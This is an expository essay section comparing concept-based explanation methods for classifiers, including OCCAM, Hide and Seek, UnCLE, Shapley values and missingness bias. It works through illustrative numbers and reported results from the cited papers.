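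Researchers have dealt with the same problem for several years in concept bottleneck models, which score each named concept and then classify by a weighted sum of the scores. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 for concepts and deleted any whose name had a text-encoder similarity above 0.85 to a class name, because keeping them would "defeat the purpose of an explanation". For a dataset of ten classes, this filter removed "a cat", "a deer", "cars" and seven others. Without any filters, the three concepts with the largest weights for "automobile" were "cars", "car" and "a car". With the filters, four wheels and a steering wheel had the largest weights, and accuracy barely changed.

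A filter on names can miss concepts it should remove and delete useful ones. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) discards every concept whose text contains a class name. Applied to OCCAM, this would remove "macaw" but keep "parrot" and "avian", and it would delete the useful concept "macaw's beak". *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) filters more broadly, by asking a language model for synonyms of the class, the groups it belongs to and related species. That would probably catch "parrot" and "avian". However, Oikarinen and colleagues' filter deleted "truck driver" for being too close to "truck", although a driver is a separate concept that a classifier might well rely on.

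A filter on names can also miss concepts that cover most of the object without naming the class. A macaw's feathers cover most of the bird, so removing "feathers" or "plumage" can come close to removing the macaw. A filter that compared outlines could catch this, for instance by setting aside any concept whose region covers most of the labelled object. It would also keep concepts that name the class but cover little of the picture. ACE's explanation of "basketball" usefully showed that the ball mattered less than the jerseys, and a filter on names would have deleted the ball.

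*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who has access to a classifier's outputs but doesn't know what the classes are, so a class name would be informative to them. A language model writes a short description, an image generator draws it, and the classifier scores the drawing for the chosen class. Nothing is removed from real pictures. Rules turn the latest score and its trend into verbal instructions, such as to make a large or small change, and the language model rewrites the description. After many rounds, the method returns the words from the highest-scoring descriptions.

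For this reader, "macaw" is the best possible answer, and Carnemolla and colleagues count closeness to the true class name as a success. Their words describe what is enough to give a drawn picture a high score, while OCCAM looks for what a real picture needs to keep its score. The words are also not independent features, because the classifier's scores steer the search for them.

### Hide and Seek

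OCCAM identifies the concepts in a given picture, while *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) starts from a concept and searches for pictures that show it. The user supplies a list of concepts and a collection of pictures, which need no labels, and the method uses SigLIP for the rest of the preparation.

1. Turn a phrase such as "photo of a person smiling" into a vector with SigLIP's text encoder, and adjust the vector in two ways described below. Call the result $v_c$.
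2. Find the 50 pictures whose vectors are most similar to $v_c$.
3. Divide each picture into square patches and compute the similarity of every patch to $v_c$. With $\mu_c$ for the mean of these similarities and $\sigma_c$ for their standard deviation, select the patches above

$$\tau_c = \mu_c + 1.5\,\sigma_c.$$

4. Hide the selected patches in seven ways: with blur, black, white, a neutral colour, noise, blurred noise, or the opposite hue. Keep the version that best removes the concept according to SigLIP. If $\phi$ is the image encoder and $\tilde{x}_f$ the picture with filling $f$, this is

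$$\tilde{x} = \arg\max_{f}\; \cos\big(\phi(x) - \phi(\tilde{x}_f),\; v_c\big).$$

5. Send both versions to the model and record the fall in the class score, $M(x) - M(\tilde{x})$. This is the local explanation.
6. For the global explanation, average the falls over the $K = 50$ pictures and divide by their standard deviation $s_c$:

$$A(c) = \frac{1}{s_c}\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[M(x_i) - M(\tilde{x}_i)\big].$$

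Different fillings in step 4 suit different kinds of concept. Changing the hue leaves edges and texture intact, so it can remove "blond" without removing the hair. Choosing the filling doesn't involve the classifier, so the features and their removal remain independent of it.

Suppose the concept is "bushy tail", the class is "fox", and the collection holds only fox pictures. All the numbers in this example are invented. In one picture, the patches have a mean similarity of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.04, so the threshold is 0.08. The patches on the tail, at about 0.11, are above it, and the grass, at 0.05, is below. The difference between the original and the edited picture has a similarity to $v_c$ of 0.31 with black filling, 0.22 with blur and less with the other five, so the method uses black. The fox score falls from 0.90 to 0.60, a fall of 0.30. With five pictures instead of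 fifty, the calculation might continue like this, with two more concepts for comparison:

| Concept | Falls in the fox score | Mean | Standard deviation | Global score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bushy tail | 0.30, 0.20, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 2.8 |
| Snow | 0.80, 0.05, 0.00, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.7 |
| Whiskers | 0.010, 0.011, 0.009, 0.010, 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.0006 | 15.8 |

Tokas and colleagues divide by the standard deviation to lower the rank of concepts with noisy scores, for example those for which SigLIP has a poor vector. But the falls for "snow" may vary because the classifier relies on snow heavily in some pictures and not in others, which is useful to know. The division also ranks "whiskers" first, although hiding them changes the score by only 0.01. The example exaggerates the problem, because falls this steady are unlikely in fifty real pictures. Still, the global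 score reflects both the size and the consistency of an effect, and Tokas and colleagues tell users to rely on the ranking of these scores. Printing the plain mean beside the ranking would let readers tell large effects from small but consistent ones.

The threshold in step 3 also selects about 7% of the patches on average, whatever the concept, which is too much for an earring and too little for a beard or a sky. If a user entered "macaw", the method would hide only the most macaw-like patches and not the whole bird. This makes the class-naming problem milder than in OCCAM, but the score then applies to a part that SigLIP selected and the user did not name.

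The two adjustments in step 1 deal with faults in SigLIP's vectors. One subtracts the average vector of a large set of words, because text vectors share a common offset that has nothing to do with the concept. The other, Löwdin orthogonalisation, makes all the concept vectors on the list perpendicular to one another. This helps separate concepts that SigLIP confuses, such as "baldness" and "male", but it makes each vector depend on the other concepts on the list.

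If two concepts are nearly the same, the second adjustment can do harm. Suppose "dog" and "canine" have a similarity of 0.9, an angle of about 26 degrees. To bring them to 90 degrees, the procedure turns each vector by about 32 degrees. The new "dog" vector is then further from the original than "canine" was. Tokas and colleagues advise users not to enter such pairs. They also note that a concept must occupy a region of the image, which rules out lighting, for example.

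### Agreement with reference scores

To test the global scores, Tokas and colleagues needed a measure of each concept's importance. For each concept, they took 100 pictures that contained it, painted its region black and averaged the fall in the class score. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the regions came from existing annotations, and the test covered 26 concepts and two classes, "male" and "attractive". For COCO-Stuff, a collection of pictures of objects and scenes, other models outlined the regions, and the test covered 103 concepts and 20 classes.

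The researchers then compared the order of the reference scores with the order that each method gave. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. On CelebA, the results for three classifiers were as follows:

| | ResNet18 | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.615 | 0.507 | 0.421 |
| TCAV | 0.319 | 0.213 | 0.192 |

A third method, which fits a concept bottleneck model as a surrogate for the classifier, reached at most 0.291. Hide and Seek clearly did better, although a correlation of 0.4 to 0.6 leaves many concepts in the wrong order. The reference scores, like Hide and Seek's own, come from hiding regions, which may favour it over the other methods.

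On COCO-Stuff, the correlations fell to 0.315, 0.342 and 0.257. TCAV stayed below 0.12, but the best surrogate reached 0.214 on ConvNeXt, not far behind. The results are probably weaker partly because, in most of the 2,060 concept-class pairs, the concept has little to do with the class. Hide and Seek chooses pictures by concept, not class, so many of the pictures it uses for a pair may not show the class. Their class score is then close to zero before anything is hidden and can hardly fall. Many of the reference scores may be close to zero for the same reason, which would make their order mostly noise.

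Defining concepts in words also avoids a problem with TCAV, which needs example pictures of each concept. When Tokas and colleagues inspected TCAV's examples for COCO-Stuff, they found 27 of 170 concepts wrongly labelled, including "beak", "eye" and "clock", and removed these before the comparison. Hide and Seek needs only a phrase and a collection of pictures.

Hide and Seek depends on its encoder rather than on example pictures. With ResNet18 on CelebA, the correlation was 0.615 with SigLIP, at most 0.409 with CLIP, and at most 0.354 with OpenCLIP-H, an open version of CLIP. Without the two adjustments to the vectors, the correlation with OpenCLIP-H was 0.186, worse than TCAV. The number of pictures mattered much less, since anything from 15 to 100 gave a correlation of about 0.6 on CelebA. The pictures need not come from the classifier's own dataset. The correlation was 0.571 with faces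 from LFW, another collection. It was 0.463 with UTKFace, partly because those photographs are cropped so tightly that hats and necklaces are often out of the frame.

In a further experiment, Tokas and colleagues added a coloured block to a share of the training pictures, with one colour for each class, and trained a separate classifier for each share from 0% to 100%. The more pictures had the block, the more a classifier could rely on it and ignore the real content, so a good method should give the ordinary concepts lower scores. Hide and Seek's average score followed this decline with a correlation of 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff, while TCAV's showed no significant relation on either. This is good evidence that the scores depend on the classifier and not just on the pictures. It doesn't show that individual concepts are ranked correctly, because the test uses only their average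 score.

### Parts that can replace one another

Both OCCAM and Hide and Seek hide one concept at a time, so they can overlook parts that can substitute for one another. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen. Removing the headlights need not change the answer, because the tyres and windscreen are still enough, so Ding and colleagues accept an unchanged answer in such a case. A small fall in the score shows that the classifier could do without the part in this picture, but it may still have used it.

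The language model's description of the macaw classifier did not account for this distinction. From the small falls for "beak" and "eye", the model inferred that the classifier did not rely mainly on the shape of these parts. But a classifier that could recognise macaws equally well from either the beak or the feathers would also show only a small fall when the beak alone was removed.

Tokas and colleagues' work seems to include a real case. They studied PRUE, a model that marks crop fields using two satellite pictures of the same area, one from the planting season and one from the harvest. When they hid areas of complex cultivation in either picture alone, the model's average score for "field" hardly changed, but it fell considerably when they hid them in both. They conclude that PRUE has learned that such areas look different in the two seasons. A simpler reading is that one view of the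 area is enough for PRUE. Under either reading, hiding the concept in only one picture would have made it look irrelevant.

Shapley values handle this better because they also include what a part adds when other parts are missing. Suppose a classifier gives a car a score of 0.9 if the tyres, the windscreen or both are visible, and 0.1 if neither is. Removing one part at a time gives both parts a relevance score of 0. But each part adds 0.8 when the other is hidden and 0 when the other is visible, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. Together, the two values account for the whole difference of 0.8.

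The computation that led Sun and colleagues to use a surrogate would be modest for a list as short as OCCAM's. Three concepts require eight versions of the picture and ten require 1,024, and the classifier can process all of them as ordinary queries. Overlapping concepts are harder to handle. Removing "macaw" also removes the beak, so concepts that contain most of the others would have to be dropped before the calculation.

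## The case for one explanation method across many models

The inventors of LIME also made a general case for methods of its kind. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argued for keeping the explanation separate from the model, so that either can change without the other. Later papers add that many models now sit behind a company's server. Put together, the argument runs like this:

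1. People often need to explain models that they can only query.
2. Organisations replace their models more often than researchers replace a good explanation method, so a method tied to one model soon goes out of use.
3. Explanations in terms of the same features let people compare models.
4. Readers who have learned one form of explanation need no retraining when the model changes.
5. It is therefore better to have one method and one set of features for many models.

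Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "This is not bad." and two classifiers that judge whether a text is positive. One is a logistic regression on single words, and the other is a neural network that uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that people can't interpret. LIME explained both classifiers by assigning weights to words in the sentence. For the network, "not" and "bad" both had positive weights because it responded to the two words together.

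### UnCLE

LIME belongs to a family of methods that differ mostly in their last step. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2024), in *ConLUX*, used this to move four of them from pixels and words to concepts at once. They renamed the framework UnCLE in a revision of February 2026. All four methods work in three steps:

1. Produce predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about the input, such as "this superpixel is visible" or "this word is present".
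2. Sample. Pick combinations of yes and no, build an input for each, and record the classifier's answer.
3. Learn a simple expression that predicts the answers from the predicates.

UnCLE replaces the first two steps and leaves the third unchanged. Its predicates must be concepts that a short phrase in ordinary language can describe and that a person can easily judge to be true or false of the input.

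In the text example, a classifier built on BERT, a language model from Google, labelled a film review negative. Ordinary LIME gave large negative weights to "however" and "falls", but a reader can learn little about the review's content from those words. For the concept version, GPT-4o listed the review's main topics. The explanation attributed the negative label mainly to the film's emotional impact and its direction and script, while the "stunning visuals" and "passable plot" counted somewhat in the film's favour.

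A review has no region to paint over, so in step 2 a language model writes a new sentence of 5 to 20 words that satisfies the chosen concepts. Suppose we keep only two concepts from the review, and the classifier gives these scores for "negative" (the numbers are invented):

| The new sentence criticises | Score for "negative" |
|---|---|
| Direction and script, and emotional impact | 0.9 |
| Direction and script only | 0.8 |
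| Emotional impact only | 0.4 |
| Neither | 0.1 |

From these four answers, the learning steps would produce the following, if LIME counted all variants equally:

| Method | What it computes | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | The weights of a linear formula fitted to the scores | Direction and script 0.6, emotional impact 0.2 |
| Kernel SHAP | Shapley values, estimated by a regression that weights the variants differently | The same two numbers, which add up to 0.9 − 0.1 |
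| Anchors | A rule that is enough to secure the classifier's answer | If the review criticises the direction and script, the answer is "negative" |
| LORE | A decision tree, from which it takes one rule for the answer and others for changing it | The same rule, and: without that criticism, the answer is "positive" |

LIME and Kernel SHAP agree here because there are only two concepts. With three or more, they can differ.

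For images, UnCLE takes its concepts from SAM, the outlining model that *Explain Any Concept* also uses. The 2024 version masked the outlined objects. The revision uses an image generator, Blended Latent Diffusion, to blend them into the background. In one picture that the image classifier YOLOv8 labelled "punching bag", LIME highlighted scattered superpixels, while the concept version highlighted the bag and a child. This shows that the classifier partly relies on something other than the bag.

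Another example is less useful. YOLOv8 labelled a picture "pickup", and the rule from ordinary Anchors included parts of the vehicle and the house behind it. With concepts, the rule was that the picture contains the pickup truck, and LORE's counterfactual was that the label would be "bison" without the truck. These rules are much easier to read, but they have the same fault as explaining "macaw" by the macaw, and they lose the original rule's information about the house.

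### How well UnCLE works

The sampling step goes wrong if a generated sentence or picture doesn't contain the concepts it should. Liu and colleagues found that the generated variants met the request 96.8% of the time, so about 32 in every 1,000 would have the wrong label in the learning step. Shortening the instructions to the language model by 30% made little difference.

They measured faithfulness differently for rules and for scores. For a rule $g$, an input $x$ and random variants $z$, they used

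$$\text{coverage} = \Pr\big(g(z)=1\big), \qquad \text{precision} = \Pr\big(f(z)=f(x) \mid g(z)=1\big).$$

Coverage is the share of variants to which the rule applies, and precision is how often the classifier gives the answer that the rule predicts on those variants. For a counterfactual rule, the predicted answer is a different class. In the film example, if each combination is equally likely, the Anchors rule has 50% coverage and 100% precision. A rule based on emotional impact would have the same coverage but 50% precision.

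LIME and Kernel SHAP were tested by masking the most important predicates and recording the average fall in the score (AOPC, as in region flipping) and the share of inputs for which the classifier's answer stayed the same. The tests covered film reviews, fake news, three image collections, and yes-or-no questions about pictures. The table gives the average gain in percentage points and the results for Qwen2.5-VL, an Alibaba model that answered the questions about pictures.

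| Method | Measure | Average change | Qwen2.5-VL, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | Coverage | +11.2 | 10.5 → 21.8 |
| | Precision | +13.0 | 75.4 → 93.1 |
| LORE | Coverage | +9.5 | 8.5 → 21.8 |
| | Precision | +10.6 | 64.7 → 73.2 |
| LIME | AOPC | +16.4 | 24.5 → 40.7 |
| | Answer unchanged (lower is better) | −14.8 | 21.2 → 5.1 |
| Kernel SHAP | AOPC | +15.1 | 31.6 → 39.8 |
| | Answer unchanged (lower is better) | −13.8 | 16.9 → 3.0 |

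Liu and colleagues report an average fidelity gain of 56.8%, which must be a relative figure. The largest relative gains were in the coverage of rules for text. For BERT on film reviews, the coverage of Anchors rose from 3.9% to 24.5%. The initial coverage was presumably low because a rule about particular words applies to few sentences.

I put less weight on the AOPC gains. The test masks a given percentage of the predicates, and an object usually covers more of the picture than a superpixel. Masking the top tenth of the objects may therefore remove much more of the picture than masking the top tenth of the superpixels, and the classifier's score would fall further even if the ranking were no better.

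A comparison with other concept methods avoids this difference in size. Liu and colleagues used each explanation to predict whether the classifier would keep its answer on new variants. For YOLOv8 on ImageNet, the predictions were correct 82.7% of the time using *Explain Any Concept*, 88.1% using Kernel SHAP with UnCLE, and 92.4% using all of UnCLE's forms of explanation together. But these variants were changed concept by concept, as UnCLE's own training samples are, which may have favoured UnCLE.

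The human study had 18 participants, all graduate students who knew machine learning but not explanation methods. Each saw a picture, YOLOv8's label and an explanation, and then predicted whether the label would change for each of five altered versions of the picture. When participants predicted that the label would stay the same, they were correct 63.9% of the time with scores from *Explain Any Concept* and 72.0% with rules from Anchors. When they predicted that it would change, they were correct 82.8% of the time with scores and 97.0% with rules from LORE.

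Both explanations used SAM's outlines, so the study mainly compares rules with scores. Liu and colleagues screened the participants with a counter-intuitive explanation and kept only those who followed it. The results therefore apply to readers who trust the explanation over their own judgement.

### Models that return no scores

Russo and colleagues call query-only access the norm for deployed systems but give no figures. Customers and outside auditors certainly do usually have only this access, but a model's developer can inspect its workings and has reasons to. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that some fields may require exact explanations for legal or ethical reasons, and that users' corrections are easier to build into a model whose workings are open.

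Models also differ in how much they return when queried. Many services return only a label or a piece of text, but some explanation methods need more. OCCAM subtracts one class score from another, and Hide and Seek needs the probability of every word when it explains a captioning model. When Liu and colleagues tested UnCLE on DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, they told the model to reply 1 or 0 and calculated a score from the probabilities of the two replies.

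Anchors and LORE do not need scores, because their rules predict only the classifier's label. LIME and Kernel SHAP could treat the labels as scores of 1 and 0, but they would then miss a drop in the classifier's score from 0.95 to 0.55 that left the label unchanged. A single framework therefore still works on a service that returns only labels, but it offers fewer forms of explanation.

### Replacing the model, and replacing the helpers

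UnCLE's history supports the premise that models change faster than methods. The 2024 version explained Llama 3.1 and the revision explains DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-VL, but both use the same learning steps, which date from 2016 to 2018.

However, the helper models changed too. In 2024, Llama 3.1 wrote the new sentences and a plain mask hid the objects. By 2026, DeepSeek-V3 had replaced Llama 3.1, and an image generator had replaced the mask. LIME needed only a segmentation algorithm, whereas a concept method depends on several large models that go out of date as quickly as the classifier does.

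The choice of helper seems to matter little for average fidelity. In the prediction test on film reviews, accuracy was 92.6% with DeepSeek-V3 and 90.3% with Qwen2.5 7B, a much smaller model. For images, switching to another generator changed accuracy from 91.6% to 91.4%. Individual explanations may still have changed, so a comparison of two versions of a classifier should use the same helpers for both. Otherwise, differences between the explanations may come from the helpers.

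### The same concepts across several models

*Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) recommends fitting several kinds of model to the same data and checking whether their explanations agree. Agreement is easier to check when the explanations have the same form. Tokas and colleagues ran the largest comparison of this kind with named concepts, using Hide and Seek on ten captioning models, including GPT-4o, to find out which objects lead a model to describe a person as male or female.

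For each caption, they subtracted the total probability of the female words from that of the male words, such as "he". A concept's relevance was how much this difference fell when they hid the concept. They ranked 79 objects for each model and counted how often each object was among the 20 most male-linked or the 20 most female-linked.

| Male-linked | Models | Female-linked | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
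| Tie | 9 of 10 | Cake | 7 of 10 |
| Toaster | 8 of 10 | Hair dryer | 6 of 10 |
| Backpack | 7 of 10 | Teddy bear | 6 of 10 |
| Sandwich | 7 of 10 | Carrot | 6 of 10 |
| Bottle | 6 of 10 | Umbrella | 6 of 10 |

If the rankings were random and independent, an object would on average reach a given top 20 in two or three of the ten models, and one or two of the 79 objects would reach it in six or more. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the counts for the tie and the toaster, but it could explain any single count of six.

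Hide and Seek chooses the pictures and the patches to hide without using the captioning model, so all ten models are tested on the same ones. This makes the comparison fair, but a mistake in the choice can affect all ten results. If SigLIP's patches for "tie" often included a beard, hiding them would make captions less male regardless of what the model had learned about ties. Tokas and colleagues note that earlier studies using human annotations found similar trends, which makes it less likely that such a mistake is the whole explanation.

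In their test of five image-text models, Russo and colleagues removed each model's third most influential concept first, then the second as well, and then all three. They adjusted the rankings for size so that large regions did not win automatically. Accuracy fell at every step:

| Concepts removed | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Other three CLIP models | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 64–77% | 78% |
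| One | 23% | 22–27% | 29% |
| Two | 11% | 11–13% | 17% |
| Three | 7% | 8% | 14% |

One suggestion is that SigLIP may spread its decisions over more of the picture. But the three concepts removed were chosen separately for each model, so those removed for SigLIP may have been less informative. Removing the same concepts from the same pictures for all five models could separate these possibilities. OCCAM's features would allow this because they come from outside the classifiers.

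### The same mask in different architectures

A shared set of features makes models comparable only if removing a feature has the same side effects in each of them. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found that ResNet-50, a convolutional network, often changed its prediction when they blacked out small patches of an image, even unimportant ones. The new predictions included "crossword puzzle" and "maze", which resemble the pattern of black squares.

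A vision transformer, which processes a picture as a set of patches, can leave out the hidden patches. In the same tests, a transformer that did this mostly kept its original prediction. But leaving patches out requires changing the program that runs the model, so someone with only query access cannot do it.

Transformers also stay more accurate than CNNs when part of a picture is missing. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, cite an experiment that removed a random half of each picture. DeiT-S, a transformer, kept an accuracy of 70%, while ResNet50, a CNN, fell to 0.1%. LIME hides about half of the regions in a typical variant, so with a similar mask it would reveal something about DeiT-S but almost nothing about ResNet50.

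Masking can also bias a classifier towards one class. According to *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), masking unimportant regions can push a medical classifier towards "healthy" while the tumour is still visible. If only one of two classifiers had this bias, every concept would seem to matter more to its "tumour" score than to the other's. A simple control is to mask regions that should not matter to either classifier, and to compare concepts only if both classifiers' scores stay about the same.

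### Equal scores and different use

A concept can have the same relevance score in two models that use it differently. Suppose two bird classifiers both give a picture a score of 0.9, and hiding either the beak or the tail lowers the score to 0.8. When both parts are hidden, one classifier gives 0.7 and the other 0.1. The first adds up small pieces of evidence, while the second needs at least one of the two parts. Removing one part at a time gives each part a relevance score of 0.1 in both models. The Shapley values differ, at 0.1 for each part in the first model and 0.4 in the second.

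Jiang and colleagues found this kind of difference between real architectures. They divided 5,000 ImageNet pictures into 49 patches each and searched for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the original score when everything else was blurred. Then they removed patches from these sets and counted the smaller sets that still kept half of the score. They found about 330 of these smaller sets per picture for VGG19, an older convolutional network, and about 7,270 for Swin-T, a transformer. VGG19's confidence fell quickly as patches were removed, while Swin-T's fell gradually.

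Much of the difference came from how the networks rescale their internal values. When the researchers replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation in otherwise similar networks, the count fell by about 80%. Some of this may reflect how the networks react to blur rather than how they combine evidence. The researchers stress that these are averages, and that on many pictures all the networks use similar features.

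They also tested directly whether models use the same regions. They made a heatmap with one model, revealed the most relevant pixels first, and recorded how quickly another model's score rose. Heatmaps from older convolutional networks worked well for all the models, but those from ConvNeXt, a newer design, worked much less well for the older networks. The older networks seem to rely on a smaller set of features that newer ones also use. Making the heatmaps required gradients, but revealing pixels and recording the score requires only queries, and this part of the test would work just as well with named concepts.

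Canizales and colleagues come closer to showing how concepts combine, because they count how often each minimal set of concepts occurs across pictures with the same outcome. These counts would distinguish a classifier that needs both the beak and the tail from one for which either is enough. Their method erases concepts inside the model, but Anchors and LORE can search for similar combinations by only querying the model.

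### One form of explanation for every reader

The premise about retraining people has the least evidence. Ribeiro and colleagues report that people without expertise used LIME's explanations to choose which of two text classifiers would work better on new data, so people can at least use one form of explanation with two models. The UnCLE study used only YOLOv8. To test the premise, researchers would have to train people on explanations of one model and measure how well they predict another model's outputs.

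This premise is also in some tension with UnCLE, whose main attraction is that it offers several forms of explanation. Rules helped the students more than scores did, and Ribeiro and colleagues themselves argue that different readers need different explanations. They mention one case where users found 41 rules overwhelming and another where a user patiently worked through 29,050. The list of concepts and the choice of forms can still stay the same across models, but that is a weaker claim than that everyone should learn one form.

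### What the queries cost

Replacing superpixels with concepts makes each explanation slower. Liu and colleagues measured the average time per picture:

| Method | Original | With UnCLE |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 2.35 s | 12.31 s |
| Kernel SHAP | 2.11 s | 12.45 s |
| Anchors | 3.75 s | 7.67 s |
| LORE | 6.87 s | 13.45 s |

LIME used 1,000 variants in both versions, so the generator added about a hundredth of a second per variant. Anchors needed 71 variants with concepts and 193 without. When Liu and colleagues gave several methods the same amount of time, UnCLE was less accurate than the others at very short times but more accurate at longer ones.

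The reported monetary cost is zero because the helpers and classifiers ran on the researchers' own machines. A commercial service would charge for the queries. At a tenth of a cent per picture, explaining one decision with 1,000 variants would cost a dollar. OCCAM needs only one query for the original picture and one for each concept, but it doesn't test combinations of concepts.

Outside features make models easier to compare because the edited inputs can often be reused. Hide and Seek's test of 79 objects, with 50 pictures each, requires 3,950 edited pictures, and the same ones can be used for all ten captioning models. Only the queries, up to 7,900 per model, have to be repeated. The variants for LIME and Kernel SHAP can also be reused. Anchors chooses its next variants based on the classifier's earlier outputs, so a new model would need at least some new ones.

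## When the chosen features are not the ones the model uses

When the same feature set is used to explain many models, its faults affect the explanations of all of them. Some of these faults come from the choice of features, and better measurement cannot correct them.

### One ear, two cues

Suppose a classifier gives a picture a fox score of 1.0. The shape of the ears contributes 0.2, and the texture of the fur inside them contributes 0.8. If $s$ and $t$ are 1 when the shape and the texture are present and 0 when they are absent, the score is

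$$f = 0.2\,s + 0.8\,t.$$

A method that removes named objects, as OCCAM does, would have "ear" on its list. Removing the ears removes both their shape and their fur, so the score falls by 1.0. That figure is correct, but a reader who sees "ear: 1.0" will probably think of a pointed triangle. The reader will then expect the classifier to recognise a fox with wet, matted ears, but the classifier would give that fox a score of 0.2.

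The auto-encoder method of Apicella and colleagues can fail in the opposite direction. Suppose its latent variables capture only the outline of the ears. The decoder then rebuilds the ears as smooth pointed patches, and the fur stays in the remainder, which the method adds back so that the classifier receives the exact picture. The outline gets a relevance score of 0.2 and the remainder gets the other 0.8, but the explanation lists only latent variables, so it leaves out the 0.8. The reader sees a small positive score for shape and no sign that anything is missing. A relevance rule that ignores biases would do worse, since it would divide the full 1.0 among the latent variables and credit the fur to the shape.

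If the ear were split into two features, both methods could return 0.2 for "ear outline" and 0.8 for "fur inside the ear". But nobody would think to split it this way without already suspecting that the fur mattered to the model.

### A cue that is not on the list

Some cues are missing from a feature set because the method cannot express them. Hide and Seek needs a region to hide, so Tokas and colleagues rule out lighting and happiness. The boundary between features the method can and cannot express is not sharp, though. When they ranked skateboard pictures by the score for "blurry", the top three all had visible motion blur. An evenly dim photo is harder, since no patch is darker than the rest.

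A classifier can also rely on the absence of a concept. *What is Missing?* (2026) studies neurons that become active when a concept is absent, and finds that inserting the concept into a natural picture lowers their activity. A wolf classifier might, for example, rely on the lack of a collar. OCCAM lists only what is visible in a picture, so it could not give this reason, and removing objects from the picture would not reveal it. Someone would have to add a collar and see whether the wolf score fell.

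Most often, a cue is missing because nobody thought of it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to rely on a cue planted in one class: a hospital's tag on an X-ray, vertical stripes or a blurred background. They counted a classifier as relying on the cue if adding it to pictures from other classes made the classifier assign more than 85% of them to the class with the cue. They then compared these classifiers' explanations with those of normal classifiers, using only pictures without the cue, because someone who doesn't know about a tag has no reason to look for pictures that have one. None of the methods they tested, including heatmaps and TCAV, could reliably tell the two kinds of classifier apart.

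They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, and told only one group which false cues to look for. No type of explanation helped people notice the fault without this hint. With it, only TCAV helped, and only for visible cues. TCAV can test a concept such as "tag" well enough, but only after someone has thought to include it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports, in contrast, that explanations contain significant information about unknown false cues. Both findings can be true, since a heatmap may contain information that a person cannot see. The EDS result is therefore more encouraging for automatic checks than for people reading the explanations.

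Users can sometimes tell that a list of features is incomplete. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) describes a method that picks phrases from a prepared bank, and suggests extending the bank when all the phrases match poorly or their ranking is unstable. This works only if the missing cue is unlike every phrase in the bank. A bank without "fur inside the ear" may well contain "pointy ears", which would match the same pictures and hide the gap.

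### One name for two things

In the toy case, "ear" combines a cue the classifier barely uses with one it uses heavily. OCCAM's "feathers" has the same ambiguity, because removing the feathers removes the macaw's colours, texture and most of its outline at once.

*When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) found a real case in a model that detects signs of pain in sheep's faces. The model first labels the state of each facial part, then classifies the animal from those labels. In twelve test pictures, it labelled six of eleven noses "extended V" where the human annotation was "shallow U". All six were in pictures that the model classified as pain-free, and the wrong label added between 0.25 and 0.37 to the evidence for "no pain". The paper concludes that this part of the model had learned some other visual cue that goes with healthy sheep, so the feature helped prediction even though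 its name was wrong.

The case covers only twelve pictures, and the nose feature was part of the model rather than a feature from outside. It still shows that a relevance score can be accurate when the feature's name is wrong. The nose feature contributed 0.25 or more to the decision, so a test that only removed it would have confirmed the explanation. A comparison with human labels exposed the error.

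A more direct check is to change one property and keep the other. In the toy case, filling the ears with a smooth colour lowers the classifier's score by 0.8, while distorting their shape but keeping the fur lowers it by 0.2. This check requires an image generator that can change one property alone and a person who has guessed which properties to separate.

### Features that go together

Splitting "ear" into shape and fur leaves another problem, because nearly every fox picture has both. If two features always occur together, we have to decide whether to credit each one for its effect on the classifier's output or for the information it gives about the picture.

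Shapley values make the choice explicit. They require a score for every incomplete set of features $S$, and researchers fill in the unknown features in two ways:

$$v_{\text{obs}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big], \qquad v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

The observational version on the left draws the unknown features $X_{\bar S}$ only from values that occur together with the known ones. The interventional version on the right draws them from the whole collection, regardless of the known ones.

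Suppose ears like these are rare in the collection, so the average score is close to zero, and the shape never occurs without the fur. In the observational version, knowing the shape is as good as knowing both, so either feature alone brings the expected score to 1.0, and each gets 0.5. The interventional version gives 0.2 to the shape and 0.8 to the fur. If the classifier ignored shape, the observational version would still give shape 0.5.

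In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show the same effect in health records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement to predict death within five years. The observational values attributed part of the prediction to body mass index, which was not an input to the model, while the interventional values attributed none to it.

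This objection to the observational version is less decisive than it looks, because the interventional version also has a fault. It runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as a person with a large waist and a very low weight, or a fox's ear with no fur. The model has learned nothing about such cases, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary.

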